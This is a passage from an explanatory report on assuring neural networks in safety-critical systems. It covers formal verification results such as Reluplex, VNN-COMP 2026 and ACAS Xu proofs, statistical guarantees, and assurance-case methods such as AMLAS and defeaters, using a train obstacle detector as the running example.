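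In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to support ReLUs, and it splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only when necessary.

Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever outputs "no turn needed" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The proofs took about eight hours in total. They also proved a property of the score for "no turn needed" when the intruder is distant and much slower. That took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and they ran out of time on four others.

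Some properties did not hold. For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice differed from the table, which confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property.

### Results of the 2026 verification competition

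Developers of such tools compare them in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The main track of 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, many in about two seconds each. The table shows its results on selected benchmarks.

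| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's operations and the range of inputs, as well as the network's size. A full set of proofs was found for the largest network, while α,β-CROWN failed on 77 problems about far smaller transformers, which contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. Most image properties state that the network's answer stays the same when every colour value in a picture changes slightly, often by one or two steps on a scale of 255.

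The 94% applies to a selected set of problems, so it doesn't estimate the chance of proving a property of an arbitrary network. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and some of the people who proposed benchmarks removed easy problems or those with known counterexamples. A problem can also be solved by showing that the network lacks the property, as happened with the traffic sign classifiers.

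Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but the results are still far from safety targets. One competition benchmark uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The best network for changes of two steps out of 255 classified 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the answer was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of this size would alter it. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of eight steps, 57% of answers were correct and 35% were also proven stable against changes of that size. An obstacle detector that may miss only 3 obstacles in 10,000 needs a far lower error rate than these networks have before robustness becomes the main concern.

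### Proofs about a network in a control loop

Correct advice at one moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart. When one aircraft turns, its new position changes the network's inputs, and a second later the network gives new advice. A proof of safety must therefore cover the whole sequence of advice and movement.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an aircraft collision-avoidance system controlled by a neural network was safe. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so that it had a finite number of possible inputs and a computer could run it on each one. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude. The system would be safe if no path led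 back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other.

The search assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, which made the task easy for the system. Even so, it usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

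The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found another near-collision at 964 feet per second.

The successful proof applies only to the system with rounding, and it checks the separation between aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that analysts could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging its set of starting states.

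Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. For aircraft that start at different altitudes, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions, so about 14 out of 15 tests of that size would find none. But this also means the failures may be rare in service. A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but an assessor still needs the operational profile to judge whether it is frequent enough to matter.

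Proofs about conventional collision avoidance also depend on assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes models of a related system, ACAS X, that are provably safe under assumptions about, for example, the pilot's reaction time.

### The missing definition of a pedestrian

To prove that a network is correct, engineers need a formal definition of the correct answer. For collision avoidance, the original table provides one. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) build a system whose answers match this table at every point on a grid of inputs. They run the network at every grid point and store every disagreement with the original table in a smaller table, which the system consults first. In the best designs, the network agrees with the original table on at least 97% of the points. The combined system takes almost a thousand times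 less space than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice. The guarantee does not cover inputs between grid points, and the system reproduces any errors in the original table.

No such table exists for camera images, and "contains a pedestrian" has no formal definition in terms of pixels. If engineers could write one, they would have little need for a network. Most proofs about image networks therefore concern *local robustness*. Katz and colleagues call a network robust within a distance δ of an input x if it gives the same answer for every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ.

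Local robustness does not guarantee correctness, since a detector that always answers "clear" is perfectly robust. Even if the answer for the original picture is correct, the proof covers only tiny variations of that picture. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a train at 120 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second. If nobody photographed a person in grey clothing in fog, robustness around the existing photographs is no evidence that the detector would recognise such a person.

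Some researchers replace the missing definition of a vehicle with a second network that generates images. In another competition benchmark, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image. The property to be proved is that another network can estimate the distance roughly correctly from that image. This property is precisely defined for every image the generator can produce, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. However, the relevance of a proof to real driving depends on how accurately the generator represents real conditions. If it never produces images with fog or a dirty lens, the proof does not apply to those conditions.

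### Two objections from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar concern about conventional software. Proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They also pointed out that both people and programs can make mistakes in proofs. Finding such a mistake reveals nothing about the product's true failure rate, which could be very low or very high.

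They expected better techniques to make mistakes in proofs much less of a problem, and there has been progress. The competition now includes problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and another tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. SobolBox, which gave two incorrect answers, samples inputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such a result as "high-confidence but unsound".

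Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved problems. It had no incorrect answers, although its developers used an AI coding assistant to write it in two months. Assessors may not have to trust whoever wrote such a tool, human or AI, if the tool also outputs a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee Reluplex's proofs because the tool itself rounds. The 2026 organisers still found that an input very close to the limit can count as a counterexample on one computer and not on another. A proof that leaves a margin larger than the rounding error avoids the problem.

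Researchers have made less progress on the gap between the description and reality. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers in other fields allow for it with safety margins. A bridge designer, for example, plans for heavier loads than the bridge should ever carry. Software usually has no measure of stress comparable to load. A collision avoidance network is a partial exception, because its inputs are physical quantities. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 50 feet, engineers can try to prove a property for errors of up to 100 feet. They can allow for extra noise in a camera image in the same way, but they have no scale for measuring fog or unusual clothing as a slightly larger error.

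Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they believed that no problem yet qualified. Showing that a small network matches a table at every grid point arguably qualifies now, but showing that a network will keep two aircraft apart does not yet, since even the idealised version of ACAS Xu contained surprises.

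### Statistical guarantees that resemble proofs

Generalisation bounds, randomised smoothing and conformal prediction rest on theorems, but their conclusions are probabilistic and depend on random samples, so they do not prove that a network is safe.

The simplest *generalisation bound*, or limit on how much worse a network can do on new data, is Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to a finished network and a fresh random sample:

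P(measured and true error rates differ by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of samples. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives n = ln 40/(2ε²). To estimate an error rate to within 1 in 10,000 (ε = 10⁻⁴), testers need 3.69/(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 180 million samples.

The zero-failure bound needs only 30,000 error-free samples to show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more, mainly because it has to work for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the variance is about 2,500 times smaller. Hoeffding's inequality also gives the same margin whatever the result, so it doesn't benefit from the absence of errors as the zero-failure bound does.

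Bounds that use the training data instead of a fresh sample are weaker, because training selected the network to fit those data. The bound must therefore hold for every network that training could have produced. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once raises the number of examples required from 180 million to about 14 trillion. Newer bounds use better measures of a network's complexity. Kaindl and Kramer cite a large comparison in which many of these measures failed to predict how well networks perform on new data, though some showed promise. They suggest that developers could already use such measures to choose between networks. All these bounds assume that new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones.

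*Randomised smoothing* gives a statistical form of local robustness. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the network's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change to the image smaller than a certain size can alter it:

size of change = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. The system estimates p by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the permitted change is 2.33σ.

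With colour values between 0 and 1 and a σ of 0.25, this comes to 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input image, that is less than half of one of the 255 colour steps per value. At ten images a second and 95% confidence for each, up to 1,800 of the 36,000 guarantees issued in an hour could be false. A higher confidence level reduces that number but requires more copies. As with other robustness guarantees, the answer may be stable but wrong.

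*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set how cautious a system should be. Suppose a detector gives each image a score for how likely it is to contain an obstacle. The developers collect 3,333 random obstacle encounters that they did not use in training, and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them. The next obstacle is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 3,334, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 1 in 3,334, or about 3 in 10,000.

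Supporting this same limit with the zero-failure bound would take 10,000 encounters. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the developers might have collected, so it does not give 95% confidence in the particular threshold they chose. The guarantee also averages over all conditions, so the detector could miss most people in fog and still satisfy it. And if one of the examples was very hard to recognise, the threshold may be so low that the train keeps stopping on a clear track.

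Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include methods of this kind. NNV's developers use their method for networks too large for their other methods, and say it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Using a proof in a failure-rate claim

A proof can reduce the testing needed to support a failure-rate claim by ruling out a class of failures. Suppose a collision avoidance network is allowed to give dangerous advice in at most 1 encounter in 10,000. Engineers prove that it never does so when its own aircraft is fast, which is the case in 90% of encounters. Any dangerous advice must then occur in the other 10%, where the network can fail in up to 1 encounter in 1,000 and still meet the target. To support that limit, testers need 3,000 failure-free encounters in which the aircraft is slow, instead of 30,000 encounters of all kinds.

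The reduction in testing depends on the 90% figure, which comes from the operational profile. If fast aircraft account for only 80% of encounters, the limit for the rest is 1 in 2,000, and the test takes 6,000 encounters.

The assessor also has to allow for the chance that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose that chance is 1%. In the worst case, the network would fail in every encounter the proof was supposed to cover, which adds 0.9% to the average failure probability, or 90 times the limit. As with doubts about a prior, a short test removes most of this risk. After 1,000 failure-free encounters inside the proved region, the worst case adds only about 3 in a million. These tests bring the total to 4,000 encounters, still far below 30,000.

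When a property holds for most inputs but not all, analysts can calculate the probability that an input violates it. In the small network with inputs x1 and x2, suppose the limit for y is 0.35 and all permitted inputs are equally likely. Dividing the inputs into four equal squares and applying interval bounds proves that two squares are safe and leaves two undecided, so the failure probability is at most 50%. Further splitting lowers this upper bound towards the true value of 1 in 32. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates such upper and lower bounds for an ACAS Xu property. In the paper's comparison of methods, a branch-and-bound method ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem, so these calculations can take a long time even for small networks.

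For a train's obstacle detector, the most useful proofs may concern the software around the network. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of proving that a system produces a certain output only if two modules agree. Engineers could similarly prove that the train always brakes when the network finds an obstacle in at least 6 of 12 successive images, however long the software has been running. This proof would rule out a counter that overflows after a month, which staged encounters of ten minutes each would not reveal. Engineers would still need 10,000 encounters to show that the network itself recognises obstacles often enough.

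## How does an assurance case combine tests, proofs and design arguments?

An assessor of the obstacle detector may receive the results of thousands of staged encounters, a proof about the braking software, failure rates for the hardware and the design of a monitor. None of these alone shows that the detector misses an obstacle less than once in 10⁷ hours. In an assurance case, the developers explain how they together support that claim, so that the assessor can see where the support is weakest.

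### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, use the Claims-Argument-Evidence notation. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. An *argument* is the rule that connects the two, and a claim without support is an *assumption*. The notation has five standard argument steps, which researchers derived from real safety cases. All five occur in a case for the obstacle detector:

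- *Concretion* makes a claim more precise. "The detector is acceptably safe" becomes "on the listed lines, at up to 120 km/h, it wrongly reports a clear track less than once in 10⁷ hours".
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as misses due to the network and misses due to the hardware.
- *Calculation* derives one value from others, such as misses per hour from misses per obstacle and obstacles per hour.
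- *Substitution* replaces one thing with an equivalent, such as obstacles in service with staged ones.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects the lowest claims to documents.

Each step needs a *side claim* that justifies it. The decomposition is valid only if its parts cover every way the detector can miss an obstacle, and the substitution is valid only if staged obstacles are at least as hard to detect as real ones. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their diagrams for brevity, but a real case has to include them. Much of the judgement in a case concerns these side claims, because even an entirely correct test report can prove little if the side claim is false.

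### A compact case for the obstacle detector

The example below uses a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which Gleirscher and colleagues set for a slow freight train. They conclude from published performance data that a single machine-learning channel cannot meet it, so the example's detector combines a camera network with a laser monitor that checks for unbroken reflections from the rails. The train brakes if either detects a problem. The division of the target is illustrative.

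| Cause of a missed obstacle | Share of the target, per hour | Possible evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and monitor both miss it | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 25,000 staged encounters without a joint miss | Staged obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones |
| Conditions outside the design domain, such as heavy snow | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Weather records and tests of the visibility check | The list of conditions is complete |
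| Undetected hardware failure | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Measured failure rates and a fault tree | Redundant parts fail independently |
| Fault in the surrounding software | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Proof that the train brakes when either channel reports an obstacle; SC 3 development | The number itself, because development records give no failure rate |
| Anything the other rows omit | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | None | Everything |

The share in the first row can be divided further. Suppose the network misses at most 1 obstacle in 100, and the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles that the network misses. Together they miss at most 1 in 10,000. If a train meets an obstacle once in 3,000 hours, that is at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ misses per hour, which is within the share. The monitor's figure covers only obstacles the network has missed, so multiplying the two figures doesn't require the network and the monitor to fail independently.

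Designers can use these figures to see how good each part has to be, but the figures do not shorten the test. Supporting the monitor's figure would take about 30,000 encounters, while testing the pair directly against its share takes 25,000. At ten minutes each, those 25,000 encounters would take about 174 days of continuous running. A justified prior belief could shorten the direct test, but Littlewood and Rushby's argument, which requires a channel that may be fault-free, does not apply because a laser check can miss a person lying flat.

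Dividing the target has made the test longer. Testing the detector against the whole target would take only 10,000 encounters, but those encounters would not cover the other rows. They would almost never include a hardware failure that occurs once in a hundred million hours, or a kind of weather that the testers did not stage.

The remaining rows need different reasoning. Counting every undetected hardware failure as a missed obstacle is cautious if staff find such failures within a day, because a train has less than a 1% chance of meeting an obstacle in that time. The share for excluded conditions allows 9 misses per 100,000 obstacles. More than 9 in 100,000 encounters probably happen in heavy snow alone, so the train must recognise such conditions and slow down or stop.

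Two rows also depend on the rough estimate of one obstacle in 3,000 hours. If trains meet obstacles ten times as often, the same 25,000 encounters support a claimed joint miss rate no lower than 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is four times the whole target. Measuring the obstacle rate on the actual line may therefore be more useful than extending the test.

### AMLAS: from safety requirements to deployment

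The evidence about the network also has to show how its developers specified, trained and checked it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for this, developed by researchers at the University of York. At the end of each stage, the developers complete an argument template with their own documents, and they return to earlier stages if a later one reveals a problem.

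| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the system's hazards | The component misses at most 1 obstacle in 100 |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into measurable properties of the model | It finds a person in at least 6 of 12 images, in any pose and light |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect data for development, internal tests and verification | Images from the height of the train's camera, in every season |
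| 4. Model learning | Train the model and record their choices | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model against its requirements on separate data | Results for each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system and test the combination | Staged encounters with the network running on the train's computer |

The examples for the later stages follow the documents listed in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

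AMLAS includes checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and accuracy includes the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote. They also give an example of poor balance, a model for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

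Balanced data help a network learn about rare conditions, but estimating a failure rate requires data that follow the operational profile, so developers have to weight the results or collect a separate sample.

AMLAS also does not determine how reliable the network must be. It takes the acceptable risk as an input and assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. Developers check the translation of those requirements into model properties by expert review or simulation. One example requirement in the guidance is to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A team could produce all 34 pieces of evidence for such a requirement even if meeting the system's target required a far better network. A calculation like Pai's, which derives the required detection rate per image from a limit per flight, belongs in the second stage.

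*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) starts from known weaknesses of AI instead. For each weakness, developers set goals, turn them into requirements they can check, and collect evidence that the weakness is absent. The paper's example, from the German project safe.trAIn, is a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. This approach can reveal gaps in an assurance case, but showing that the listed weaknesses are absent does not produce a failure rate.

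### A reliability estimate built from cells

To estimate a failure rate for the network, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the operational profile with tests of how the network handles small changes to its inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

P(failure) = Σ u(i) · e(i)

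Here u(i) is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and e(i) is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. If a cell receives 1 input in 1,000 and the network gets 5% of them wrong, the cell adds 5 in 100,000 to the failure probability. The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. The cell size comes from the smallest distance between two data points with different labels.
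2. Estimate u(i) by smoothing recorded inputs into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate e(i) by generating inputs within the cell and counting the network's errors.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

The main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility to assess a classifier of points in a square, where the distribution of the points is unknown. Braband and Schäbe left this type of problem open. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They also test two similar datasets, one sparse and one dense.

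| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Cell-based estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error rate already estimates the same failure probability, so a much lower figure needs another explanation. One possible cause is that, in cells with no labelled data, the method treats the network's most frequent answer as correct, even if the network is consistently wrong there. The gap between the two figures is widest for the sparse dataset, which leaves more cells without labelled data. Until someone explains the gap, an assessor should use the higher figure.

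Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest asking people to label those cells. Their method makes six other assumptions, including that the data follow the operational profile, that inputs are evenly distributed within each cell, and that estimates for different cells are independent. In their argument template, each assumption becomes a side claim that developers have to justify.

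Images require further compromises, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test only a sample of cells around existing images. For CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures, the method reverses the ranking of two networks:

| Training | Error rate on test pictures | Cell-based estimate |
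|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 32% |
| Hardened against small changes | 16% | 9.7% |

The method adds noise that can shift every colour value by up to a tenth of its range and treats all such noise as equally likely. If a real camera rarely produces noise like this, the ordinary network may be more reliable after all.

Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, tanks and other equipment. The team first asked what would happen if each piece of data in the vehicle were late, wrong or missing. They then used a fault tree to trace how a wrong classification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They suggest setting the target by comparison with human divers or remote operators, but data on how often people fail at this task may be lacking. The study therefore shows how to connect a network's error rate to a hazard, but it does not test a network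 against an actual limit.

In a second study, a wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Hardening its network lowered its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. That seems too strong, because counting errors in a random, correctly labelled sample of encounters needs fewer assumptions. The cell method's main advantage is that it can use unlabelled recordings to estimate the operational profile and concentrate testing on small regions where errors are rare. The method covers only classification. An assurance case would need separate arguments that the network finds an object in time, locates it correctly and keeps track of it, all of which matter for stopping a train.

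### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Such doubts can be recorded in the case itself as *defeaters*. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which could affect the obstacle detector as follows:

| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The network misses people in grey clothing in fog |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The testers failed to record some misses |
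| Undercutting | An argument step | The test used only three dummies, so it shows little about real people |

Searching for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, the framework Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They argue that existing assurance cases served traditional systems well but struggled with machine learning. They ask developers to explain in ordinary language why a system has the claimed properties, and to use arguments in which the conclusion follows logically from the premises wherever possible.

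*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that in this framework, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If someone points out that the staged test used only three dummies, the claim about joint misses loses its support, and so does the hourly failure-rate claim. The developers can repeat the test with more varied dummies or show that the choice of dummy makes no difference. They can also accept the problem as a *residual doubt* if someone judges it to be small enough.

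Some developers count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the notation 9|10, which means they have resolved nine of ten. The count does not show how much confidence resolving each defeater adds. A case with 99|100 may be worse than one with 9|10 if the unresolved defeater in the 99|100 case is that nobody tested the detector in the dark.

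*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, assumptions and potential impact. The record matters most when developers dismiss a defeater, because reviewers can then check their reasons and reopen the question if circumstances change.

### Why multiplying confidences can mislead

An assessor may want to express the remaining doubt as a number. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in each of the five rows of the obstacle detector's case. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five rows hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. It could be as high as 95% if a single mistake would invalidate all five rows, and it is 75% if no two rows can be wrong at the same time. With twenty such claims, assuming independence gives 36%, but the true value could lie anywhere from zero to 95%.

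The product of the confidence figures also depends on how the author divides the argument. Splitting the hardware claim into ten smaller claims, each with 95% confidence, would lower the product even though the hardware and its evidence had not changed. A hazard that nobody thought of doesn't lower the product, because the argument has no claim about it.

Adding the doubts is safer. If the assessor has 99% confidence in each of the five rows, the doubts add up to at most 5%, so the confidence that all five hold is at least 95%, however the doubts depend on one another. Reaching 99% confidence for the joint misses requires about 38,000 encounters instead of 25,000, and no test can provide that confidence for the row covering omissions.

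When two arguments support the same claim, multiplication can cause the opposite error and overstate confidence. Suppose staged tests and simulations each give 90% confidence that the detector meets its limit. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, which suggests 99% confidence. But both may rely on the same list of obstacle types. If there is a 5% chance that this list omits something important enough to make both results worthless, the combined confidence is only about 95%.

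### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* can represent such a shared assumption. It is a diagram in which arrows show what each uncertain statement depends on, and each statement has a table of probabilities. In the example, arrows run from the list of obstacle types to both the tests and the simulations, and the calculation gives 95% instead of 99%.

Researchers also use Bayesian networks to update confidence during operation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies one to the object detector of a self-parking car. The network combines conditions that can cause missed pedestrians, such as fog, rain and poor light, with uncertainty about the detector and its data. As the car drives, it measures these conditions and calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly.

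*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian network to combine a traffic-sign classifier with a check for unfamiliar images in a simulated convoy of vehicles. If the check finds an image too different from the training data, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The check flags an image if a statistical test gives a probability below 1% for any of its three colour channels. If that probability is accurate, at least 1% of ordinary images will trigger the check, or at least 360 false warnings an hour at ten images a second. An image with familiar colours can also pass the check and still contain an obstacle that the network misses.

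In a Bayesian network, someone has to supply every probability, including those of rare combinations for which no data exist. Developers can hardly measure the probability that their list of obstacle types is incomplete, although they can measure how often a detector fails in fog.

### Subjective logic updated during operation

*Subjective logic* separates lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successful observations and s unsuccessful ones, they are:

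belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be flawed.

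During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten images without a violation give an opinion with a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Combining this opinion with the existing one slowly raises confidence in the network. If violations occur, the method also shifts some belief directly to disbelief. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from Bayesian updating here because they want confidence to fall immediately after a dangerous error. In their simulations, confidence fell immediately and then recovered slowly.

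The belief value is a problem because 0.956 corresponds to the share of cones the network finds, not confidence that it meets a requirement. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, 106 misses in 2,440 would be strong evidence that the network fails it, so belief should be close to zero. If the requirement were 90%, belief should be close to 1.

The monitor's threshold can also give misleading reassurance. The monitor would never record a violation for a network that misses four cones in every ten, so confidence in that network would keep rising. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on well-chosen thresholds and accurate data. Their simulator provides the position of every cone, but a real vehicle would need another source of data to identify the cones its network missed. The method also treats successive groups of images as independent, although they may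 show the same cones in the same light.

### Criticisms of assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous results in its favour. Defenders of assurance cases reply that developers can search for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends writing counterclaims and full counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. This protects better against bias when the critics have no stake in the result than when the developer's own team writes both the case and the objections. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

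A second criticism is that the documents can replace the safety work they are supposed to describe. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that those responsible had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

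The inquiry called for safety cases to be kept but made shorter, clearer and focused on the main risks. This is useful advice for anyone who has to assemble 34 pieces of evidence for a neural network. An assessor may learn more from a five-row table that openly shows one row has no evidence than from hundreds of pages in which every box is ticked.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument, including some based on Bayesian networks. They altered the examples that the methods' inventors had used and found that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

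Bloomfield and colleagues accept that calculating confidence is still a research topic, and expect many assessors to judge in words whether the remaining doubts matter. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to tell whether two assessors agree. For the obstacle detector, a reasonable compromise is to calculate numbers where test data support them, such as the limit on joint misses, and to list the other doubts without assigning them percentages.

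Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, object that traditional safety cases assume a stable system whose behaviour its designers understand. Developers of generative AI discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without notice. This objection applies less to a frozen obstacle detector with one task, but every retraining still makes part of its safety case outdated. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from the safe.trAIn project, therefore calls for developers to repeat verification and safety assessment as they develop the network further.

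The most basic criticism of assurance cases is that little evidence shows they make systems safer. Leveson noted that most publications about them explain how to write them or give opinions, without measuring their effect. The effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and industries that use assurance cases also take many other precautions. Defenders can fairly reply that critics have no better-tested way to combine such different kinds of evidence about a neural network. Researchers could still test part of the process, for example by planting known gaps in assurance cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

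## What do standards and regulators accept for AI components?

An assessor judges the obstacle detector's assurance case against published standards. The oldest barely mention AI, and the newer ones mostly require an argument rather than a fixed amount of failure-free testing.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

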